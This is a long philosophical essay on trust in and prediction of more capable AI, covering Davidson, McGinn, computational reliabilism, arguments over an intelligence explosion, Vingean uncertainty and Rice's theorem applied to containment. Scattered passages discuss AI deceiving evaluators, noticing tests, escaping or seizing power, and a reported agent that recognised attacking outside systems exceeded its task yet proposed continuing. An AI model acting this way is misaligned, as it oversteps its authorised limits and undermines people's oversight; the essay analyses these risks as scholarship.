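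A critic might try to reach an alien language by stages. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we cannot translate Plutonian. Davidson asked how we would know the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. Their saying so would be evidence only if we had translated their statement correctly. The same difficulty arises if people ask an AI system they understand to interpret one they don't, since they need some reason to think the first system is interpreting the second and not inventing an interpretation.

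Davidson then considered partial failures of translation. If a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, we usually conclude that he uses the word differently, not that he has misjudged the position of a mast. We can do this because we agree with him about so much else. Davidson argued that we cannot begin to interpret anyone without assuming that they are right about most things, a policy he called charity. It follows that we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts were radically different from ours.

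This is a good argument against one popular picture of superintelligence, in which a machine is obviously brilliant yet entirely unintelligible. We can see that a machine is brilliant only by seeing it achieve something, such as proving a theorem or winning a war, and by then we have already attributed aims and beliefs to it. But the argument covers only minds we could recognize, and there might be others. Davidson also refused to conclude that all speakers share one scheme, because if we cannot make sense of schemes being different, we cannot make sense of their being the same. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004), a reply in the journal *Ratio*, goes further and uses Davidson's own work to argue that alternative schemes are possible even if every language is translatable.

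A more important problem for evaluation is that a pessimist needs to show only a partial failure of understanding. People might understand a machine well on 95 topics out of 100 and still lack the concepts behind its most dangerous decision. Davidson's method also starts from the sentences a speaker holds true. If a machine says things it does not hold true, listeners who apply the principle of charity will form a coherent but mistaken account of what it believes.

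### McGinn's limits on human concepts

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher McGinn argued that some truths may lie outside human concepts. He called a kind of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping it. Monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats cannot, and people may be able to grasp things that monkeys cannot. McGinn saw no reason why other kinds of minds could not grasp things that people cannot.

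To illustrate closure, he described a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could watch a kettle boil every morning but never conceive of atoms, so it could never explain the steam. Atoms would still be real, and another kind of mind could understand them. This is an effective reply to the second half of Deutsch's dilemma, because it shows that a fact can be closed to us without being supernatural if it has an explanation that our kind of mind can't grasp.

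Deutsch would answer that the series ends with people because, unlike rats and monkeys, they became universal. The disagreement is about whether there is a threshold beyond which a mind can learn any concept, and whether people have crossed it. The history of science gives Deutsch some support. In the seventeenth century John Locke believed the true science of matter to be forever beyond us, and McGinn, who mentions the example, concedes that Locke now appears to have been wrong. But nobody can list the ideas that people are unable to have, so a long run of successes would look much the same whether or not such ideas exist.

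McGinn argued that human minds are closed to the way the brain produces consciousness. Looking inward shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. He also argued that people can't conceive of what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes, and a complete theory of how brains produce experience would apparently have to include this. He considered the long failure to solve the problem suggestive but "scarcely conclusive".

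*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) replies that a problem can resist our natural way of thinking without being beyond our knowledge. Nobody can picture four-dimensional space, for example, but a student can calculate distances in it by adding a fourth coordinate. People might similarly come to know a machine's ideas through correct formulas, without any feeling of insight. This would often be enough to evaluate the ideas, particularly where checking an answer is easier than finding it. McGinn's limited mind can also tell that the steam needs explaining. People might likewise notice that they don't understand a machine's decision and hold off acting on it, although a plausible false explanation from the machine would keep them from noticing.

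### Trust without insight

Following a trillion operations is still impractical. The standard term for this difficulty, *epistemic opacity*, comes from Humphreys. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they do not then know every step that matters to its justification. It is *essentially* opaque if they could not know every step, given the kind of creature they are. A student may come to understand a proof that was opaque at first, but the calculations in most computer simulations are essentially opaque to everyone. People therefore have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, which Humphreys called the *anthropocentric predicament*. He was writing about a mixed science in which people still use the results, and set aside the more extreme case of fully automated science.

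A review of Humphreys's 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that a process can be opaque because it runs too fast to follow, or because no explicit procedure links its inputs to its outputs. Language models have the first problem and a version of the second, since nobody wrote down the rules by which they answer a question. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) quotes a passage from the book in which Humphreys imagined slowing a computation down until a person could examine every step. He thought the computation would then become transparent, but that scientists need the speed and so must give up insisting on transparency. The glass of water example suggests that slowing a computation down might not be enough to make it transparent.

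In *Grounds for trust*, the philosophers Durán and Formanek (2018) proposed a theory called *computational reliabilism*. It holds that people have good reason to believe a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If a reliable espresso machine makes you a good cup today, you can expect another tomorrow, even if you don't understand how the machine works. A good cup from an unreliable machine gives you little reason to expect another.

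Of course, someone has to establish that the machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek give four grounds:

- Verification and validation: programmers confirm that the code correctly implements the mathematical model, and scientists compare its results with measurements.
- Robustness: models built in different ways give the same result.
- History: the techniques have a record of successes and failures in earlier work.
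- Expert knowledge: specialists approve the assumptions and judge whether the results fall in a believable range.

Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy illustrate robustness. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. Both put the epidemic's peak at nearly the same time, although the second had 5% to 10% more of the population falling ill. Their agreement is evidence that the predicted timing did not come from a quirk of either model.

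Each ground must also be reliable. A simulation that depends on random numbers is no more reliable than the program that generates them, so researchers need reasons to trust that program too. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

The theory fits climate models and epidemics well, because people wrote the equations. It gives less support when the machine has general intelligence and surpasses its judges. Verification compares a program with a specification, but nobody has a specification of good judgement to compare a language model with. Several models may agree only because they learned from the same text. Experts can reject an absurd result, but they may also reject a correct one that is far ahead of what they know, as many geologists once rejected continental drift. People can still compare the machine's output with measurements when the results eventually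 appear, for example when it forecasts the weather or designs a bridge. For decisions whose results appear late or never, people have to rely mostly on the machine's record in other work.

### Whether a good record carries over

The simplest limit on what a track record can show is statistical. If a system succeeds *n* times in a row on independent, typical cases, its record rules out only failure rates above about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, because (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ is about 0.05. A thousand flawless decisions therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. A system that makes a million decisions a day could have such a record and still fail almost 3,000 times a day.

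Humphreys later argued that counting successes is not enough to show that a program is reliable. In an example that Durán discusses, a face-recognition program almost always identifies the right suspect but then places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. The error barely changes the program's success rate, yet Humphreys thought that an error this serious could be a reason to stop calling the program reliable. Durán replies that investigators should first run the program again. If the error does not recur, it may have been bad luck. If it does, they should find the cause and state the conditions under which the program is reliable, such as when faces are uncovered. This is sensible advice for software that people can safely run twice, but it is less useful when the first serious error is irreversible.

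A good track record is harder to rely on in new situations. Durán describes the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software included parts that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket flew differently, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the 16 bits the software had set aside for it. The software's record on Ariane 4 was genuine, but it covered a range of speeds that the new rocket exceeded within a minute. A system can also have a good record for the wrong reason. One image classifier appeared to tell wolves from huskies, but it was relying on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures.

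For this reason the chapter *Beyond transparency* (2025) defines reliability as a propensity. A reliable instrument is one that *would* usually give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, if those cases arose, and its record is only evidence of this. This is the better definition, but it makes reliability harder to establish, because people have to know which differences between cases matter. Engineers can list the relevant quantities for a rocket and test each of them, but nobody has such a list for a mind that works in every field. Such a mind may also never have faced the situations that matter most, such as one in which it could seize power unopposed.

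Systems also change. Durán and Formanek assumed that researchers would eventually stop adjusting a simulation, after which a record can accumulate. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) considers medical systems that developers keep updating, often for good reasons. If wealthier people move into a hospital's neighbourhood, the old system may misjudge the new patients. But after an update, a doctor may enter the same symptoms as last month, get a different diagnosis, and be unable to tell whether the system has become better or worse on such cases. Hatherley calls this *update opacity*.

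An update can improve a system's average performance and still mislead people who learned when to trust the old version. Suppose the old version diagnoses 900 of 1,000 patients correctly and the new one 940. Those 940 may include only 855 of the original 900, plus 85 patients whom the old version got wrong. The new version's *compatibility score*, the share of the old version's correct answers that it keeps, is then 855/900, or 95%. Doctors who had learned when to rely on the old version will now trust the new one in 45 cases where it is wrong and the old one was right. Hatherley cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which people working with a system performed much worse after updates, until they learned how it now behaved. Developers can aim for high compatibility, but a much more capable successor is useful largely because it behaves differently.

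Surgeons also change their minds as they read new research, and we don't discard their records when they do. Hatherley answers that human experts can explain why their advice has changed, that small updates can alter a machine's behaviour dramatically, and that one machine may influence millions of decisions. Language models weaken the first difference because they can answer questions about their advice, although their answers may not describe what actually changed. The other two differences remain, so a record should count for less after a major update, and people have reason to give the new version low-stakes work first, as a hospital does with a surgeon who has learned a new operation.

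Later work on reliabilism therefore pays more attention to who does the judging. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats reliability as a reason to act on a result unless new evidence overturns it, and relies partly on public debate, audits and stress tests to find that evidence. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the assessment must also consider the ethical stakes, and that institutions usually have to divide the work because no individual can do it all. This partly answers the worry that a superintelligence could falsify every hospital's records, since it would have to deceive many separate groups, some of which keep their own measurements and would gain by exposing an error. The protection weakens if all the groups come to depend on the same machine, for example because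 it writes the software that stores their results.

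## The case that machine intelligence will not break away

Supporters of the succession thesis and defenders of human judgement both write about machines far more intelligent than any person. Sceptics doubt that such machines are coming, or that they will arrive suddenly. The more careful sceptics accept that AI is powerful and still improving, but they expect it to stay worse than people at some things and each improvement to be harder to find than the last. They also expect companies and governments to determine how fast AI changes the world. If the sceptics are right about the pace, people will have time to build up a record of each generation of machines before they have to rely on the next.

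### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly wrote that minds can't be ranked along a single line from small animals through human geniuses to future machines, as many writers picture them. He compared this line to the old ladder of evolution, which had fish near the bottom and humans at the top. He rejected that ladder because every living species, cockroaches included, has three billion years of successful reproduction behind it. He argued that a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and that nobody has a measurement that ranks a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

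This goes too far. An athlete who wins all ten events of a decathlon has beaten his rivals under any sensible scoring system, even though no single scale measures both pole vaulting and running. In the same way, a machine that greatly exceeded the best people in nearly every field would be more capable than they are, however anyone weighted the fields. The important question is whether any machine will ever do this. Kelly thought none would, because engineers cannot optimize everything at once. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class outrun and outlift us, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

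Language models have weakened the argument from engineering. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and can also work on mathematical proofs, though it was not built solely for either task. A general model can also run a specialized program when it needs one, as an accountant uses a calculator.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a more careful version of Kelly's argument. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Any overall score therefore depends on how much weight each task gets. Suppose a machine scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in handling objects, and a person scores 50 and 80. With equal weights, the machine leads by 67.5 to 65. Weighting mathematics at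 40% and handling objects at 60% is just as correct, and it puts the person ahead by 68 to 62.

They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman ability with errors that few people would make. They think future AI systems are much more likely to have great strengths and real deficits than to become a superintelligence that outperforms us at virtually everything, and that people will probably keep some advantages as long as brains and computers work differently.

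Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if abilities vary separately, a machine's mistake on its own shows only a blind spot. Researchers can alter a photograph in ways that no person would notice and make an image classifier misname it badly. Some critics took this as proof that the classifiers understood nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that these critics assumed a single scale of intelligence, on which anything that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle must be far below us. People have blind spots too, and we don't treat optical illusions as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. The philosophers also cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, in which classifiers followed a consistent but nonhuman method, responding to features of the altered pictures that people cannot see.

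The same caution applies when a machine does well on a test. A high IQ score may go along with other abilities in people, but a language model with the same score may lack those abilities.

The qualification "on its own" matters because failures across many unrelated tasks would be good evidence that a system is narrow. A single blind spot can also make a system unfit for a particular job. A driverless car that cannot recognize one kind of barrier is dangerous, however intelligent it is in general.

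Strange intelligence only partly supports the sceptics' case, because a machine doesn't have to outperform people at everything to succeed them. A system that was superhuman at programming, persuasion and finance could take over much of the economy while still misreading everyday pictures. Strangeness also makes testing harder. A driving examiner who sees a candidate park well can assume that the candidate knows what a red light means, because in people these abilities go together. Nobody can safely assume this about a machine, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily we may miss what it is doing.

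### Why improvement might slow down

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines would then quickly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He points out that fast growth often stops. For example, world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that it would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

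Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold, so they needed more people and money to keep up the pace. According to Thorstad, replacing human researchers with machines would not remove this problem, because the research itself gets harder no matter who does it.

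A single slow step can also hold up a whole process. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the work in a research project a thousand times faster, but the remaining tenth takes as long as before. The project then takes 0.1 + 0.9/1,000, or about 0.101, of its original time, so it runs just under ten times faster. Making the AI a million times faster would barely help, because the remaining tenth limits the overall speed-up to tenfold. Exceeding that limit requires speeding up the remaining tenth as well, and some of that work may involve building factories or power stations. Even so, a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of research into one, which is still fast, though much slower than an intelligence explosion.

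Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources put into it. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose roughly in a straight line. If intelligence had grown as fast as the number of transistors on the best chips, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which is hard to believe.

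This evidence depends on the choice of scale, because a straight line on one scale can be a steep curve on another. On the usual rating scale for chess and Go, for example, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent. With a lead of 800 points the ratio is a hundred to one, and with 1,200 it is a thousand to one. Steady gains in rating therefore multiply the odds of winning. They also carried chess and Go programs well past the best human players, despite diminishing returns. So diminishing returns may rule out an explosion without keeping machines near the human level.

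### Chalmers's defence

Chalmers's 2010 paper contains the main philosophical reply to these objections. He held that even if intelligence is not a single scale, his argument would work equally well with another term in its place. The obvious candidate is the ability to design AI systems, since we can find out whether one system designs better successors than another without ranking all minds on one scale. But this version of the argument shows only that machines would get ever better at designing machines. To show that they would also excel at medicine or diplomacy, Chalmers needs those abilities to improve along with design ability, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt.

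Chalmers responded to the objection about diminishing returns with what he called the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows almost elevenfold in 25 generations. If each gain is instead half the previous one, so that 10% is followed by 5%, then 2.5% and so on, every machine is still better than its maker, as in Good's argument, but intelligence never rises more than 22% above where it started. Chalmers therefore needs the thesis, or something close to it, to argue that steady improvement leads to an explosion.

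Chalmers's evidence for proportional gains was Turing. He thought the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. These objections are convincing. Chalmers shows that proportional gains are possible but gives little reason to expect them to continue through many generations. Thorstad does not show that they will stop soon, either, and many discoveries may remain.

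### Naam's estimate

Thorstad's examples come mostly from other fields, but the writer Naam (2026) examined AI research itself in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He concluded that its feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and he admits he could be wrong, like the many forecasters who have underestimated AI.

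Some of his data come from OpenAI, and he repeated them a month later in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (2026). The company's use of tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) grew 124-fold per researcher, but the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Token use doubled nearly seven times, and each doubling came with about 7% more experiments on average. OpenAI's models also needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their scores on coding tests had suggested.

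Tokens are a poor measure of input, because an agent that checks its work three times uses more of them without doing more research. The number of experiments is a doubtful measure of output, since one well-chosen experiment can be worth fifty bad ones. The number may also depend mainly on how many chips are free to run experiments, in which case even a perfect AI researcher would hardly raise it. That hardware shortage would still be a bottleneck, but we would learn little from it about how useful the AI's ideas are. Naam's figures show that a great deal of AI activity has so far produced a modest increase in one kind of work, but they don't establish how much faster the field is learning.

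Naam also examined whether millions of copies of a model could together do what one copy cannot. He found that extra agents mostly add speed, and that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly. Probability helps to explain this. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 500 attempts give a 99% chance that at least one succeeds, but no number of attempts will solve a problem that needs an idea the model never has. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not fully independent. And somebody has to recognize the right answer among the wrong ones, which is easy with a formal proof and much harder with a proposed research direction.

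### Institutions and the speed of change

Chalmers's argument also assumes that nothing stops the machines or their makers from using their abilities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that ordinary institutions will slow that use considerably. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products and from people and firms adopting them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. People would remain in control, and controlling AI would become a growing share of their work. The essay also dismisses superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized", an objection that faces the same difficulty as Kelly's claim.

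In an online comment on an Anthropic chart showing how much of its research AI now does, Narayanan used programming as a precedent. On many teams, AI now writes nearly all the code. These teams ship software moderately faster and still need engineers, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. Many people had expected software output to explode and engineers to become obsolete at this point. Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that people can specify, while people keep the essential work between tasks, which is hard to specify. He also notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole, by most measures, has slowed. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

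This is good evidence about the wider economy, but it applies less well to AI companies. A hospital has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it uses a new system, while an AI company can give its researchers a new model on the day it finishes training. Kelly's essay makes the related point that in medicine, no amount of thinking can replace experiments on living cells, but many experiments in AI research run on computers. AI companies, where self-improvement would happen, may therefore lack the slow steps that protect the rest of society.

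Narayanan partly accepts this. He considers the human bottleneck essential for staying in control, and thinks fully closed self-improvement could remove it and so is a good target for regulation. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July talk to machine-learning researchers, he defended the normal-technology view "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. With that condition, the view is a reasonable account of how AI spreads, but it cannot be evidence that no discontinuity will come.

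### What the "self" in self-improvement is

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. If it is only the model, whatever judges the model's work is outside it. To keep improving without people, the system would also have to improve the judge, which requires some signal that the new judge is better than the old one. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker, which amplifies whatever is already there until it becomes noise. Agents with the same training add little variety to the loop.

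His evidence is the summer experiment in which agents could build the software they needed but kept using approaches that had plainly failed. This weakness is real but may be temporary. Narayanan's own work found similar limits in creativity and judgement, but he leaves them out of his argument because developers might overcome them soon.

AI research also has some good outside checks already. One is pretraining loss, which a program can calculate and which no model can lower on unseen text merely by approving of its own work. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes Patel's argument from November that AI research resembles the kinds of mathematics at which models suddenly improved, because people can check its results and give models thousands of rounds of practice. Patel is probably right about making a known method faster or cheaper. Salvaggio's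 argument is stronger for choosing a research problem or deciding what a good assistant should do, where any automatic score is only a rough substitute for what people want.

### How the sceptics' predictions have fared

Several confident predictions have failed. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a proven record of prediction) gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025 (Williams, 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*). Kelly could find no measure of AI's power that doubled at regular intervals. There is now such a measure in software, where the length of the tasks that leading models complete successfully half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. Kelly also asked why human intelligence couldn't already be the maximum, but in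 mathematics, at least, AI has now gone beyond what people had achieved on their own.

In November, about six weeks after Naam said there was no sign of acceleration, the AI evaluation organization METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on tests at nearly twice their earlier rate. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and withheld some of the best evidence from publication. Even if the finding is right, Naam's main estimate could still be correct, because a process can speed up without being able to keep speeding up unaided.

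Other predictions have held up. No machine yet beats an average person at everything, and AI systems still make the odd mistakes that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith summarizes, found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit cost more than the last. On the chart that Narayanan discussed, the share of Anthropic's research at the highest level of automation was still zero.

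Williams, who is sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their best arguments concern only the speed and scale of AI's development, not its direction. These arguments are reasons to expect slower self-improvement and patchier superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI's largest effects will take decades is still untested, since they published it only in April 2025.

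## Whether people can predict what a more capable system will do

Machines already outperform people in many fields, even if the sceptics are right that no machine will soon outperform them at everything. Chess players face such machines every day, so the problem of prediction arises even without superintelligence. Whether people can predict what a more capable machine will do depends heavily on whether they want to know its exact next action, only the result it will bring about, or only that it will stay within certain limits.

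### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that people cannot predict a superintelligence. He means that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict its specific actions, even someone who knows its final goals. It is a proof by contradiction, so it begins by supposing the opposite:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
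2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. The person is therefore as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.

The argument works only if its first line refers to all, or nearly all, of the machine's decisions. A beginner at chess can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture when his queen is taken, without being a grandmaster herself. She might predict 35 of his 40 moves and still lose because of the other five. The argument is therefore consistent with people predicting most of what a superintelligence does, although the decisions they miss may be the ones that matter most.

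The step from the second line to the third assumes, without saying so, that the person makes the prediction unaided. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety, makes this assumption explicit when discussing Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. According to the entry, Deep Blue's programmers gave up their ability to predict its exact moves "(without machine aid)". With machine aid, they could have run a second copy of the program on the same position and read off its move, without becoming any better at chess. In a comment under the entry, a reader asks whether someone could do the same on paper, but this is as impractical as working through a language model by hand.

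People can also predict a decision when someone tells them about it beforehand. A patient may know every step of her operation because the surgeon described it, though she could not have planned it herself. A machine that announced its plans and kept to them would be just as predictable, however intelligent it was, but its announcements would be useful only if it was honest.

Running a second copy of a system to predict what the first will do has limits. The copy shows only how the system would act in the situations people give it, and they cannot test it on next year's events. The copy also needs about as much computing as the original, so the prediction may arrive only just before the action. If the system is dangerous, people have to run the copy somewhere it can do no damage, and there it may notice that the situation is artificial.

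Yampolskiy allows that people can make statistical predictions that are better than chance. But he concludes that unpredictability means AI can never be completely safe, and this doesn't follow from his proof. People can predict that a strong chess program will make a legal move, even though they can't predict exactly which one, because the programmers wrote code that allows no others. To guarantee safety, people need to know only that every action will be acceptable. Defining which actions are acceptable is much harder outside a board game, but that is a different problem from predicting a superior mind.

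### Predicting the result without the moves

People are often fairly sure what result a more capable agent will achieve but unsure exactly what it will do to get there, which Arbital calls *Vingean uncertainty*. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its exact chess moves, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to think it would beat most opponents.

The chess rating scale puts numbers on this. If a player's rating is *d* points above her opponent's, her expected score per game is

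1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A gap of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 1/10), or about 0.91. In a match of ten games without draws, an opponent who is 400 points weaker has only about one chance in a thousand of avoiding defeat. Predicting the moves is far harder. Suppose that a spectator guesses the stronger player's move correctly half the time. Her chance of guessing all 40 moves of a game is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. As the gap in strength grows, the result becomes more certain and the spectator will probably guess fewer of the moves.

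You can be much surer of the result of a game against Deep Blue than of the moves that lead to it. Arbital explains this with an imaginary player, RandomBlue. Before each turn, you write down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you should expect different results. If you always leave a 5% chance for moves that look like blunders, RandomBlue will more likely than not make one within 14 moves, and you can expect to do well against it. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks like a blunder, you should expect to do worse than before, because it preferred that move to all the others after looking further ahead than you can. Your list of probabilities does not include your knowledge that Deep Blue chooses moves *because* they lead to winning.

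Treating a surprising action as a sign of superior insight is riskier outside chess. If a medical system recommends a bizarre treatment, doctors may assume that it has detected something they missed, when the recommendation actually results from one of machine intelligence's strange blind spots. Observers should credit the system with superior insight only if it has a strong record on problems of the same kind.

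Greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater surprise, either. Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the two sides. But a superintelligence playing noughts and crosses would surprise nobody, since many children know how to force a draw. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, contrasts this game with chess and pinball. After a few bounces, tiny errors in measuring a pinball's path grow so large that no player, however intelligent, can predict where it will go. A more intelligent machine could only react faster or choose shots that avoid the most chaotic parts of the table. Chaos therefore limits what machines can predict too. This makes it less plausible that a superintelligence could escape by making one remark to its keeper that sets off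 a long chain of events, although a machine that could keep adjusting its plan would not need to foresee the whole chain.

An AI system that builds a more capable successor also faces Vingean uncertainty, because it has to approve the design without knowing what the successor will do in each situation. Like Deep Blue's programmers, it has to rely on a general understanding of how the new system makes decisions.

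### When knowing the goal is enough

In a set of comments from 1998, several writers objected to Vinge's image of an opaque wall across the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Singularity and Predictability* (1998), pointed out that if nobody could know anything about the world after superintelligence, there would be no reason to try to make it turn out well, since no present action would have foreseeable effects on it. He thought people could predict some things with reasonable confidence. For example, he expected a superintelligence to spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and competing machines to behave in some of the ways economists expect of rational agents.

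Bostrom also argued that such machines would have the technology to reshape the world, so their values would determine what it became. Each plausible set of values therefore has an end state towards which the world would tend, as a marble in a bowl tends towards the bottom wherever it starts. Someone who knew the machines' values might predict the end state without predicting any of the steps towards it. Bostrom admitted that even this could be difficult. For instance, it's hard to work out what arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure, and harder still to imagine living there.

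The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that people can predict something without being certain of it, by giving some possibilities a higher probability than others, as informed people did when they expected Bill Clinton to beat Bob Dole in 1996. People can also rule out some possibilities. No machine is likely to send a signal faster than light, and in 1982 researchers proved from physics already known in the 1920s that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Some calculations would take too long on any computer.

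Nielsen is right that the future after superintelligence would not be completely unpredictable, but this is a low standard, since nearly everything is predictable to some extent. Knowing that a machine cannot travel faster than light does not help someone decide whether to let it run a power station. Nielsen conceded that such limits are less interesting than the future of political and economic institutions, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about that future.

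Bostrom's method could predict more, but only under the right conditions. In chess, the programmers supply the goal, the program is strong enough to achieve it, and the rules prevent it from doing anything else along the way. The method fails if two equally strong programs play each other, because knowing their goal does not tell us which one will win. It also works poorly when a goal can be met in many different ways. Suppose that a delivery company gives a very capable system the goal of cutting average delivery times. Managers can be fairly sure that the average will fall, but they can't tell from the goal whether the system will plan better routes or drop the customers who live furthest away. Yampolskiy similarly notes that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them have bad side effects.

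People often do not know what goal a system has. Bostrom assumed that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. The developers of present models cannot install values so directly, because training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes the resulting failure, *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. It cites an experiment in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had fitted its behaviour equally well on every training level, so more levels of the same kind would not have shown which goal it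 had.

Knowing a system's task may do little to help people predict what it will do. Großmann quotes METR's investigation of a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent recorded that attacking outside systems went beyond what its task allowed, but it also noted "However task impossible, peers doing it" and proposed to continue.

People can make some predictions about an agent without knowing its goal. Arbital suggests that if they found a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could guess that it was built to move electrical power efficiently, though not what the power was for. Energy and money are useful for almost any goal, so people can expect a capable agent to seek them. They can also expect its future actions to have results similar to those of its past actions. But an agent gathering resources for a bad purpose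 may look exactly like one gathering them for a good purpose.

### The halting problem and the harm problem

Another argument against prediction comes from the mathematics of computation and does not depend on comparing levels of intelligence. In 1936 Turing showed that some questions about programs are *undecidable*, meaning that no single procedure answers them correctly in every case. His work led to what computer scientists now call the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program may not settle the question, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

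Suppose that a procedure, H, could always determine correctly whether a program will stop on a given input. A programmer could then use H to write a program, C, that takes the code of any program and checks whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. C runs forever if H's output is "stops", and stops if the output is "runs forever". When C is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong about C, so no such procedure can exist.

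Henry Gordon Rice generalized this result in 1953. He proved that every question about what programs do is undecidable if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. One example is whether a program correctly identifies prime numbers. Rice's theorem does not cover questions about how the code is written, such as whether it has more than a hundred lines.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this mathematics to safety. They showed that anyone who could always recognize a harmful program could also solve the halting problem:

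1. Suppose that a procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input. Write a larger program that first runs T on that input, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. T cannot harm anyone while it is cut off. The larger program is therefore harmful if T stops, and harmless if T runs forever.
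4. The procedure could therefore reveal whether T stops by checking whether the larger program is harmful.
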